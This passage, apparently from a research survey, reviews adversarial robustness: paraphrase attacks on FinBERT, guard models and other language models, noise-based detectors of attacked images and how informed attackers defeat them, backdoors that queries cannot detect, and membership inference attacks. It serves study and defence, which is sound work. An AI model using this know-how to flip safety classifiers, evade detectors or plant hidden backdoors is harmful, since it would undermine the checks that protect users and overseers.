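The bound on the share of attackable texts was nearly useless here. Even a tighter version, which replaces λ\* with the squared sensitivity, reached 100 per cent at a budget of about 0.2, and no real paraphrase lay within about 0.25. The version with λ\* was looser still because the direction in which FinBERT's embedding moves most easily is far from the direction that changes its score. The median ratio of λ\* to the squared sensitivity was about 110 with blended words and 30 with real paraphrases, so the embedding could typically move 11 times as far as the score with blended words and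 5 times as far with real paraphrases.

### Where the linear approximation fails

At the largest budgets, the linear model built from real paraphrases classed about 97 per cent of sentences as attackable, but testing all the paraphrases produced flips for only 39 per cent.

Part of the gap arises because the linear model allows mixtures of paraphrases that match no actual sentence. Suppose two paraphrases each lie 0.4 from the original and 0.1 from each other. The first lowers the score by 1 and the second by 0.2. Moving from the second to the first lowers the score by 0.8 over a distance of 0.1, or 8 per unit, while moving from the original to the first lowers it by only 2.5 per unit. If the original has a margin of 2, the linear model predicts a flip at a distance of 0.25 or less, but neither paraphrase flips it.

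The approximation's error also grows roughly with the square of the budget. With blended words, the predicted and actual changes in score agreed closely up to a budget of about 0.03, an eighth of the distance to the closest real paraphrase. Beyond that, the actual change was smaller than predicted.

The search also covered the mixtures only sparsely. The number of paraphrases needed to cover them all evenly grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 35 directions, halving the spacing multiplies that number by 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore treat a failed search as weak evidence of safety, as with images. Their caution is supported by a different attack, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. They searched the model's internal representations for damaging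 words, then rewrote the result as natural text. They report a success rate of 93.4 per cent in tests that included FinBERT and the same collection of sentences, although their rules for acceptable changes differ.

The correlation covers 184 sentences that flipped, out of 185, but the search found flips for only 39 per cent. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, though the correlation may include paraphrases beyond the largest budget in the search.

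The search results show that sentences differ in how easily they flip. Testing 4 random paraphrases per sentence found flips for 11 per cent of sentences, and testing 25 found flips for 31 per cent. If every sentence had the same share of label-changing paraphrases, 11 per cent with 4 would imply about 52 per cent with 25. The lower figure means that some sentences flip readily and many hardly ever do, so there is variation for a score to predict.

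### Different attacks find different texts vulnerable

Older experiments suggest that a text's vulnerability may depend on the attack. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) attacked classifiers of film reviews and tweets. Their attacks included TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which swaps words for near-synonyms, and BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements. For each attack, they ranked the texts by the smallest change in meaning that let it succeed. The rank correlation between the two attacks was below 0.2 for every classifier and dataset. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that mostly the same images were hardest to attack with either of their two methods.

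Raina and Gales attribute the attacks' success on different texts to their different rules about which replacements are acceptable. A sentence's key word may have no close synonym on one attack's list but several on another's. On the film reviews, each of four attacks fooled the classifiers on 61 to 85 per cent of the texts the classifiers had originally got right, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96 to 98 per cent.

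The target classifier's confidence was a poor guide to which texts were vulnerable. The researchers scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable texts that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. For film reviews attacked with TextFooler, confidence scored 0.244, while a small network trained on the embeddings of three other classifiers scored 0.461. Under the BAE attack, the network did no better than confidence. A score that predicts the success of one text attack may therefore be a poor predictor of another's.

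### Harmless rewording and deliberate attacks

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both a model's sensitivity to harmless rewording and the success of deliberate attacks on the same texts. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that existing work mostly builds paraphrases to preserve meaning and add variety, rather than to find wordings that expose a weakness. The FinBERT result, based on 184 sentences and one classifier, is the closest to a correlation across inputs, but it does not use random rewording as the predictor. No study seems to report a correlation across models between rewording sensitivity and attack success.

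Studies have shown that rewording a question can change a language model's answer. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed names or number formats in 677 maths problems, and three language models changed 28.8 to 45.1 per cent of their answers. The researchers' best internal warning score predicted these changes with an AUROC of at most 0.679. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording reduced two models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 6 to 10 percentage points, but also turned some wrong answers into right ones. A flip rate that counts these corrections along with new errors would overstate what an attacker gains.

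*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied six guard models, which check whether another model's answers are safe. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Confidence again gave limited protection against paraphrasing. Among answers confidently rated unsafe, 36 to 75 per cent had at least one paraphrase that flipped the label, compared with less than 1 per cent of those confidently rated safe. However, round figures such as 50, 60 and 75 per cent suggest that the unsafe group was small.

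They call stability under natural rewording a prerequisite for resisting targeted attacks. This is true in the sense that if a harmless paraphrase flips a text's label, anyone who finds that paraphrase can use it in an attack. But stability is not sufficient, and a model can achieve it without classifying texts any better. One of their training methods reduced flips mainly by raising all the safety scores, which also reduced accuracy. Comparing models by rewording sensitivity alone is therefore risky, since a model that labeled everything safe would never flip.

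Some studies compare random and chosen changes on the same model, but they report averages. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) altered 30 per cent of the words or word pieces in texts given to GPT-2, an early language model. The average loss was 8.91 with a single candidate change and 11.65 when the researchers picked the worst from a shortlist of 100. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the best-phrased version of a request to Llama-2-13b-chat could get twice the quality score of the worst-phrased one. Neither comparison shows whether the texts most sensitive to random changes are also the easiest to attack.

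*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures a text's instability without rewording it. It compares the text's distances to similar texts in the model's first layer with the corresponding distances in the last layer, and rates the text as fragile if those distances grow or shrink greatly. Attacks on language models were more efficient and more successful when they targeted the most fragile texts first. This suggests that local instability helps to rank texts by vulnerability, even though the score ignores the margin.

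An earlier study, *BERTops* (2022), compared a score based on a model's internal representations with the success of six attacks across ten datasets. The six rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, and only one reached the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.65 with ten datasets.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) compares how different kinds of disturbance affect an AI agent's performance, using 75 combinations of underlying model and task. For 58 of 66 pairs of disturbances, the correlation between the performance losses they caused was distinguishable from zero. The correlation was stronger when both disturbances affected the same part of the agent's information than when they were only of the same type. An agent's sensitivity to a reworded request may therefore predict its vulnerability to attacks on the request better than its vulnerability to attacks on the documents it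 reads.

As with noise tests on images, sensitivity to rewording should predict the success of some attacks better than others, depending on how the attacker searches. If the attacker tries random paraphrases from the same generator the tester used, sensitivity predicts the attack's success almost by definition.

A guided attacker uses the model's responses to choose the next wording and can reach texts that a random generator would almost never produce. *SecureForge* (2026), which looks for prompts that lead language models to write insecure code, found significantly more errors by guided search than by rephrasing the same prompts. A direct test of rewording sensitivity would therefore measure each text's flip rate with one paraphrase generator, then attack the same texts with several guided searches that use different rules for acceptable changes.

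## How attacked inputs react to noise

A defender often doesn't know whether an incoming image has been altered. Noise can also help detect this, because the model's label for an attacked image is often less stable than its label for an ordinary one. Many detectors therefore add noise to each image, or disturb it in some other way, and flag it if the model's output changes too much.

### Why noise can undo an attack

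An attack that searches for the smallest successful change stops soon after the label flips, leaving the image just past the decision boundary. Suppose a picture of a frog lies 0.25 from a flat boundary, and an attack moves it straight across to a point 0.005 beyond. If both versions then receive Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, the flat-boundary formula gives a label change in about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of the clean picture, and a return to "frog" in 46 per cent of noisy copies of the attacked one.

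The difference disappears if the attack goes further. An image 0.25 beyond a flat boundary is exactly as stable as the clean one, so a noise test cannot distinguish them.

A curved boundary can make attacked images unstable even when they lie as far from it as clean ones. Noise moves an image mostly parallel to the boundary, so if the boundary curves around the attacked image, many noisy copies cross it. For example, a clean and an attacked image might each have 3,072 numbers and lie 0.05 from the boundary, on opposite sides. With noise of σ = 0.02 and a flat boundary, each changes label in 0.6 per cent of copies. This noise typically has a length of 1.1. If the boundary instead curves around the attacked image with a radius of 10, the sideways movement brings copies of that image about 0.06 closer to the boundary and takes copies of the clean one about 0.06 farther away. The attacked image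 then changes label in about 72 per cent of copies and the clean one in about one in 80 million. The radius is 200 times the distance to the boundary, so the boundary would look almost straight in a plot of the immediate neighbourhood.

### How large the difference is

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found evidence that the shape of the boundary affects how attacked images react to noise. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent, which keeps changing an image after its label has flipped, and measured the distance from each image to the nearest boundary. Attacked images were farther away on average (0.37, compared with 0.27 for clean images), so being close to the boundary cannot explain why they reacted more strongly to noise. When the researchers averaged the network's predictions over many random directions, the attacked images appeared to lie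 in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured the persistence of images, which they define as the largest standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise up to which at least 70 per cent of noisy copies keep the label. The table gives the average persistence for some of their networks. The first five classify MNIST digits. The last two classify ImageNet photographs, and their averages are for pictures of goldfinches.

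| Network | Persistence, clean images | Persistence, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, strongest penalty on large weights | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weakest penalty | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.793 | 0.0929 |
| AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Attacked images were 13 times less persistent than clean ones on VGG16 and about 3 times less on AlexNet, but in the single-layer networks they were more persistent. Bell and colleagues point out that these networks were hard to fool, so the attacks had to change the images so much that the attacked images were often more stable than real digits. The boundary between two classes in a single-layer network is also essentially flat, so it cannot curve around an attacked image.

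If the boundary is flat, persistence is 1.9 times the distance to it, so low persistence alone could just mean that the attacks stopped early, just past the boundary. But Bell and colleagues also followed the straight line from a clean goldfinch image to its attacked version and found that persistence dropped right where the label changed. Points at equal distances on either side of a flat boundary would be equally persistent, so the drop suggests that the boundary curves around the attacked image, as the cones do.

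Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) measured curvature more directly in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They computed the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the image and found that the largest curvature was on average about ten times higher at attacked images than at clean ones. These derivatives measure how sharply the output bends, which is not quite the same as how sharply the boundary bends. Confidence is nearly constant when the model is almost certain and bends most when the model is moderately sure. In a two-class model whose logits change at a steady rate, the curvature is ten times higher at 79 per cent confidence than at 99 per cent, even though the boundary is flat. A tenfold difference could therefore arise just because the attacked images had less confident labels.

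The same researchers also showed that noise can restore much of the accuracy lost to an attack. Their attacks, tuned to make the smallest possible change, reduced accuracy to zero. Disturbing the attacked images before classifying them raised accuracy to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 93.56 and 76.13 per cent on clean images. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, fewer colour levels and two kinds of compression all worked about equally well at their best settings. The size of the disturbance mattered much more than its type. It had to be large enough to overwhelm the attack but small enough to leave the picture recognisable.

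### Covering part of the picture

A defender can also disturb an image by hiding part of it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, moved a dark square across CIFAR-10 images and recorded the network's class probabilities at each position. They calculated the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how undecided the network is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

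entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Entropy is zero when the network is certain, 0.47 when it splits its confidence 90 to 10 between two classes, and 3.32 when it gives ten classes equal probability. The detector averages the entropy over all positions of the square and flags the image if the average is too high.

The detector's accuracy depended on the attack. With a square of 7 by 7 pixels and a network that was 96 per cent accurate, it correctly sorted 96 per cent of a balanced set of clean and attacked images when the attack was JSMA, which changes a few selected pixels. It sorted 90 per cent correctly for DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary, 76 per cent for projected gradient descent, and only 62.5 per cent for BIM, a similar iterative attack. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On a different network that was 79.1 per cent accurate, the detector sorted 51.5 per cent correctly for BIM.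 These results are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues chose the best cut-off separately for each attack.

This pattern is expected from the geometry. DeepFool leaves an image close to the decision boundary, where hiding a few pixels easily changes the output. Iterative attacks can push an image well past the boundary, and Li and colleagues found that the resulting images often had entropies much like those of clean ones. Walter and colleagues describe flat regions, which are the extreme case. A small square can also cover many of the pixels that JSMA has changed.

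The score does not isolate the effect of hiding part of the picture, because it averages the entropy itself rather than the change in entropy. An image the network was already uncertain about scores high even if the square has no effect. A comparison with the entropy of the uncovered image would separate this existing uncertainty from the square's effect, but the study does not include one.

### A statistical test, and attackers who know about it

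Roth and colleagues' test uses the direction in which noise moves the logits. Suppose a network labels a picture "truck" and gives "frog" a lower logit. The detector adds noise many times and measures the frog logit's average gain on the truck logit. It compares this with the usual gain for real trucks. If the usual gain is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average gain of 1.5 is 3.5 standard deviations too high, which suggests that the picture is an altered frog.

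The detector repeats the comparison for every rival class and flags the image if any gain exceeds the cut-off for that pair of classes. The researchers set the cut-offs on clean images to keep false alarms at around 1 per cent. Noise rarely gave the original class the highest logit again, so reclassifying a noisy copy would not have corrected the label. But the class that gained most was usually the right one, and a second classifier trained on these gains labelled 92.7 per cent of attacked images correctly on their best CIFAR-10 network.

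Detectors of this kind lost much of their accuracy once attackers took them into account. The table shows the drop in Roth and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attacks detected (false alarms), ordinary attacker | Attacks detected (false alarms), informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 75.5% (2.8%) |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 81.3% (4.1%) |

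On WideResNet, the share of attacked images that the second classifier labelled correctly fell from 92.7 to 56.0 per cent. Without a detector, an adversarially trained version of the same network scored 55.2 per cent under projected gradient descent, so most of the apparent advantage was gone. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticizes the test for assuming that the peculiarities of standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples. Dziedzic and Krishnan likewise concluded that disturbing the input gives almost no protection against informed attackers unless the network was trained with the same disturbance.

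### Why reliable detection is hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack and classifying the attacked image correctly are equally hard, apart from a factor of two in the size of the attack and differences in the computation needed.

Suppose a detector accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. We can turn this detector into a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2. If the detector accepts the incoming image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the incoming image for an image the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because the clean original is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector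 has labelled it correctly.

This search is far too slow for a real network, but it makes claims about detectors easier to judge. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the claimed results implied a classifier much more robust than any known. When he wrote, the best accuracy without extra training data on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 4/255 was about 79 per cent.

The theorem shows why the figure of 99.1 per cent in the WideResNet results was suspicious. If the detector caught that share of all possible attacks of size 8/255, there would be a classifier with roughly 95 per cent accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. The figure for informed attackers implies only about 66 per cent accuracy, which is much more believable but may still be too high, since a better attack could reduce it.

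### Detectors in 2026

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) tested a very simple noise-based detector on networks that classify chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina as either healthy or diseased. The detector adds weak Gaussian noise to an image eight times and raises an alarm if the median change in the network's output exceeds two standard deviations of the changes seen on clean images. With noise of σ = 0.03, it caught 94.8 per cent of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 3.0 per cent of clean images.

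These conditions suited the detector unusually well. The attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, which left the images close to the boundary. The main results also exclude failed attacks and images that the network had already misclassified before the attack. A separate test on chest X-rays included failed attacks. In that test, the detector flagged 86.1 per cent of all attacked images, and 98.0 per cent of those on which the network had originally been close to the right answer. Some of the missed images were failed attacks, which do no harm.

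The detector has not been tested against an attacker who knew about it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that nobody could adapt an attack to their detector, because noise destroys the information an attack depends on. But Roth and colleagues' detector also uses random noise, and attackers who knew about it still reduced its accuracy.

Even a false alarm rate of 3 per cent is a problem if attacks are rare. If 10 scans in 10,000 have been altered, the detector catches 9 or 10 of them and raises about 300 false alarms, so about 97 per cent of its warnings are wrong.

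Other detectors combine instability with further evidence. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by blurring, flipping or compressing it, and measures how much the labels and the network's internal features change. A separate network looks for visible signs of an attack. The whole system separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.921. Without the instability measures the AUROC was 0.887, so they helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on them. The system scored 0.865 on new combinations of attacks and 0.882 to 0.912 on attacks made on other networks. The paper didn't test attacks aimed at the detector itself.

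Harmless processing can also look like an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a pilot method for detecting attacks by comparing how several deepfake detectors responded to altered versions of an image. The method failed under realistic conditions because resaving an image as a JPEG produced almost the same pattern of responses as an attack (cosine similarity above 0.92). Many images online have gone through JPEG compression several times.

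### Backdoors and labels that are too stable

An unusually stable label can be a sign of a backdoor. The trigger usually produces the attacker's chosen label whatever else is in the picture, so the triggered image lies far from any decision boundary. A detector that looks for unstable labels would therefore rate the image as especially safe.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) turned this stability into a test. In their first example, they added a small square to the corner of 600 handwritten digits in the training set and labelled them all "7". The resulting network still classified 98.86 per cent of clean digits correctly, but labelled 99.86 per cent of digits with the square as "7".

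To check an incoming image, STRIP blends it with 100 other images, one at a time. An ordinary 8 blended with a 3 or a 5 may look like either digit or like neither, so the network's predictions vary. If the 8 has the square in the corner, the network still classifies it as a 7 with high confidence in nearly every blend. STRIP calculates the entropy of the class probabilities for each blend, averages the 100 values, and flags the image if the average is too low.

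The defender can set the cut-off using only clean images, without knowing what the trigger looks like. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. About 1 per cent of values in a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation fall below 0.28, so a cut-off there wrongly flags about 1 per cent of clean images.

At this false alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of four tests, one on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs. It missed 1.85 per cent of digits with the square, although the paper's text says that the miss rate was always below 1 per cent. It also worked with ten different triggers in the same network and with a faint cartoon that covered the whole picture. For the cartoon, the gap was narrow between the highest entropy of a triggered image, 0.0024, and the lowest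 of a clean one, 0.0035. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a normal running time of 4.6 milliseconds.

STRIP's entropy score measures how unsure the network is about each blend, averaged over all the blends. It does not directly measure whether the blends get the same label. If a clean image's blends received ten different labels, each with complete confidence, the average entropy would be zero and STRIP would flag the image. The test works because blending two pictures usually makes the network unsure.

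STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that worked only on some classes. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made the model classify pictures from seven classes, including cats and aeroplanes, as horses 98.2 per cent of the time, but it succeeded on only 19.7 per cent of ships and 12.4 per cent of lorries. If STRIP blends a triggered cat with a ship, the result may not look enough like a cat for the trigger to work, in which case the entropy rises as it would for a clean image. Clean and triggered images still had different entropy distributions, but a defender without examples of triggered images would not know where to put the cut-off. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers.

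The assumption also fails for a trigger that blending destroys, such as an exact pattern of tiny pixel changes. The network then responds to the blends as it would to blends of a clean picture.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

Even a better stability test could not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can carry a backdoor that no one can detect by querying the model with a feasible amount of computation.

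A toy example shows why queries can fail to reveal a backdoor. Digital images store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose a classifier checks whether each of 128 of these values is odd or even, and answers "speed limit" if the pattern matches a secret password. Otherwise it works normally. A random pattern matches with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A tester who tried a billion noisy images a second for a century would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of triggering the backdoor.

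Someone who knows the password can set it off in any picture by changing at most 128 numbers by 1/255 each, a Euclidean change of no more than 0.044. Every picture that the classifier labels as something else therefore has a tiny input margin, yet the backdoor has practically no effect on the noise error rate. (Anyone who could read the toy classifier's code might find the password check, so it only illustrates the problem with queries.)

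The theorem therefore rules out using stability tests to certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Noise error rates, entropies of blended images and flip rates under paraphrasing all come from queries, so none of them can reliably distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Stability tests can still find carelessly made backdoors and can be useful when a triggered input arrives. In the toy example, even slight noise breaks the password and restores the normal label, so a test for unstable labels would flag the triggered picture. STRIP would miss it, because blending breaks the password too.

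### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorem limits detection, but a defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Later theoretical work has explored this possibility, and a simple case shows how it can work. Suppose the correct score is a linear function s with no constant term, and a supplier's program computes it correctly except on one input in a million, which the supplier has chosen. Instead of asking for s(x), the user picks a random input r, asks for s(x + r) and s(r), and subtracts:

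s(x) = s(x + r) − s(r)

If r varies widely enough, both questions look like random inputs, so the chance that either is a corrupted input is about two in a million. This is true even if an attacker chose x, because the attacker does not control r.

The method depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a simple rule, and the correct labels for photographs of cats do not. But the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues offers similar protection for images, because its guarantee also holds for a network with a hidden backdoor. With a guaranteed radius of 0.58, as in the stop sign example, a password that requires a change of at most 0.044 cannot alter the result of the vote, even if no one suspects it exists.

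The guarantee covers only triggers that change the image slightly. A sticker on a stop sign or a pair of glasses on a face usually changes the image by much more than 0.58. The network may then respond to the trigger in most of the noisy copies, in which case the vote produces the attacker's label.

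## Overfitting and attacks that reveal the training data

IBM owns a US patent on using local instability as a security warning. Patent 11,494,496, *Measuring Overfitting of Machine Learning Computer Model and Susceptibility to Security Threats* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2022), describes software that measures how much a trained model has overfitted and turns the result into a probability that the model is vulnerable. The patent lists backdoors, membership inference and adversarial examples as threats. If the probability is high, the software can warn the model's owner, retrain the model or take it out of service.

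The measure, called wobbliness, comes from an ordinary noise test. The software makes about 250 noisy copies of an input and records the share that the model puts in each class. The area score is the largest of these shares, and the entropy score rises as the copies spread more evenly across the classes. A third score is the variance of the model's outputs. A low area or a high entropy counts as overfitting. The test doesn't need correct labels, and 25 inputs were enough in the inventors' experiments. When the most common label is the correct one, the area score is one minus the noise error rate.

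These scores measure local instability, which is not the same as overfitting. In an example from the patent, a model predicts pregnancy from a hormone level, and the software tests it around a level of 6.2. The model predicts "not pregnant" at 6.1 and 6.3 but "pregnant" at 6.05 and 6.35, so the area score is 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes. Predictions that switch back and forth this way probably indicate overfitting. But a sensible model that predicts "pregnant" at every level from 6.2 upwards would also give two predictions of each kind and get the same score. The scores do not account for where each label occurs, so they cannot distinguish an irregular boundary from a straight one that passes close to the input.

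Grosse and colleagues report some evidence that wobbliness increases with overfitting. They trained 15 small image classifiers with each of several methods. Networks that had first learned random labels had the largest gap between training and test accuracy and the highest wobbliness. Adversarially trained networks had the smallest gap and the lowest wobbliness.

The evidence that unstable models are more vulnerable to attack is much weaker. The patent reports no experiment that attacks a range of models to see whether the least stable are the easiest to fool. Its test on adversarial examples instead compares attacked images with clean ones. At low noise levels, the scores varied more among the attacked images on MNIST but less on CIFAR.

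Low wobbliness was the warning sign for backdoors. Noise hardly ever changed the label of an image that contained the trigger, and the measure's inventors conclude that backdoored models underfit their triggers. They could detect a backdoor by comparing the scores of 25 images with and without the trigger. The AUROC was 0.99 or more in the best cases, but the test requires a suspected trigger. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the inventors and others, found that the more reliably a trigger worked, the more stable the labels were around the triggered images. Some adversarial perturbations also produced stable labels, so high stability does not prove that there is a backdoor.

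### The simplest membership attack

Overfitting is much more directly connected to membership inference. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. An attacker who discovers that someone's record was in the training data learns that this person has cancer.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attacker's success with a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or a new record from the same population, and the attacker has to guess which it is. The attacker's advantage is

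advantage = share of members called "member" − share of non-members called "member"

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect guessing gives 1. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model labels the record correctly. The first share is then the model's training accuracy and the second is its test accuracy, so

advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy

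Suppose a model classifies 100 per cent of its training records correctly and 85 per cent of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model is correct has an advantage of 0.15, the difference between the two rates. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker labels all the members and 850 of the non-members "member", so 1,150 of the 2,000 guesses are correct, or 57.5 per cent.

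This attack is a poor way to identify whose records were in the training data. Only 54 per cent of the records it labels "member" are members, and that share falls to about 1.2 per cent if one candidate in 100 was in the training data. But its "non-member" guesses are always right here, because the model never misclassifies a training record.

Yeom and colleagues prove a similar result for any loss with an upper limit. The attacker guesses "non-member" with a probability equal to the record's loss divided by that limit. The attacker's advantage is then the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by the same limit. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for some leakage.

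Another attack, which compares each record's loss with the model's average training loss, can extract more. In one experiment, it identified more than 99 per cent of the members, and its "member" labels were correct 87.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, 69.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 50.5 per cent on MNIST. Half of the candidates were members, so the MNIST result is hardly better than chance.

### Leakage without a gap

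The same paper proves that leakage does not require overfitting. In the proof, a dishonest supplier of training software shares secret keys with an attacker. For each training record, the software uses each key to compute a random-looking input and label, and makes the model give that label for that input. To test a record, the attacker computes its inputs and labels with the same keys and queries the model. If all the answers match the labels, the record was almost certainly in the training data. With ten classes and three keys, a record that was not in the training data would pass by chance about once in 1,000 tries.

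Ordinary inputs almost never match the planted ones, so the model's accuracy on training and test data hardly changes. Yeom and colleagues built such models by adding the planted examples to the training data of image classifiers. The attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 once the networks were large enough, and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The attack worked almost equally well on MNIST, where the gap between training and test accuracy was below 2 points for the larger networks, and on CIFAR-100, where the gap was at least 80 points.

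These networks had memorised the planted examples, so they were overfitted, but the usual gap between training and test performance does not measure this kind of overfitting. A noise test around the original records would not reveal the leak either, because the planted inputs look nothing like them. The proof shows that a model can leak training data without this gap, but not how common this is in models trained without planted examples.

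Ranade and Sahai's linear model reveals which examples it was trained on even when it is trained honestly, because its errors are much larger on those examples than on new inputs. An attacker could identify almost every training example by looking for large errors, but would do badly by guessing that an example was in the training data whenever the model was right.

### Training records can be unusually stable

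Many membership attacks use the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training records. If a service returns only labels, an attacker can measure stability instead. In a linear model with two classes, confidence rises with distance from the decision boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected a similar relationship in deep networks.

The attacker starts from an input that the model labels differently from the candidate record, then moves it along the model's decision boundary until it is as close to the candidate as possible. The attacker needs only the model's labels to do this. If the final distance is above a cut-off, the attacker guesses that the candidate was in the training data. The attacker sets the cut-off using a similar model trained on known data. If the model mislabels the candidate, the distance is set to zero.

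A simpler version adds random noise to the candidate record and counts how often the model still gives the correct label. The researchers justify this with the link that Ford and colleagues described between errors under noise and distance to the boundary. A low error rate under noise suggests that the record was in the training data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also reports that training records lie farther from the boundary than others.

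The table shows how often each attack was correct when half of the candidates were in the training data. The stability attack measured distance for the two image collections and used noise for the other four.

| Training data | Simplest attack | Attack using confidence | Attack using stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
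| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Measuring stability made the attack more accurate than checking only whether the model was right, by 20 percentage points for shopping records and 17 for places visited, but it added nothing for census records. Most of these models were heavily overfitted because the researchers trained them on small datasets to match earlier work. The CIFAR-100 result implies a gap of 67 percentage points between training and test accuracy, according to the formula for the simplest attack. The attacks became less accurate as the training sets grew.

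This may explain why Sutton and colleagues found training and test images about equally vulnerable to attack. Their CIFAR-10 networks had a gap of only about 4 points. They also reported the number of images for which an attack of limited size could change the network's prediction. That number can be similar for the two groups even if training images need somewhat larger alterations.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the confidence attack, and they put the cost of those queries at roughly $0.25. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise test was the best of their label-only attacks.

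Hiding the confidence scores does not help against such attacks. A defence called MemGuard alters the scores but not the predicted label. It reduced the accuracy of the confidence attack to 50 per cent on the Texas, Purchase, Location and Adult data, but did not change the accuracy of the stability attack. The researchers compare MemGuard to gradient masking because both hide a signal without removing the underlying weakness.

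Reducing overfitting does not always protect the training data either. When the researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks on shifted copies of 2,500 images, test accuracy rose from 49.7 to as much as 58.7 per cent, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. The attacks based on confidence and distance became less accurate. But another attack, which shifted the candidate image and checked whether the label stayed correct, became more accurate, and outperformed the confidence attack on the original network. The networks had learned to recognise shifted versions of their training images, but were less reliable on shifted versions of new images. Looking only at the accuracy gap would therefore have led a developer to conclude, wrongly, that privacy had improved.

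### Why resisting attacks can cost privacy

Adversarial training is designed to make a network stable around its training images. If the network is less stable around new images, an attacker can use the difference to identify the training images. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested this with six defences in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* and found that all of them increased leakage.

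They used two membership attacks on each network. One guessed that an image was in the training set if the network's confidence in the correct class was high. The other first altered the image with projected gradient descent, then guessed from the remaining confidence. In the next table, the first two columns of figures are differences between the accuracies they report for CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the advantage of the better attack. All figures are in percentage points, so an advantage of 0.15 appears as 15.

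| Training | Accuracy gap without an attack | Accuracy gap under attack | Best measured membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.7 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
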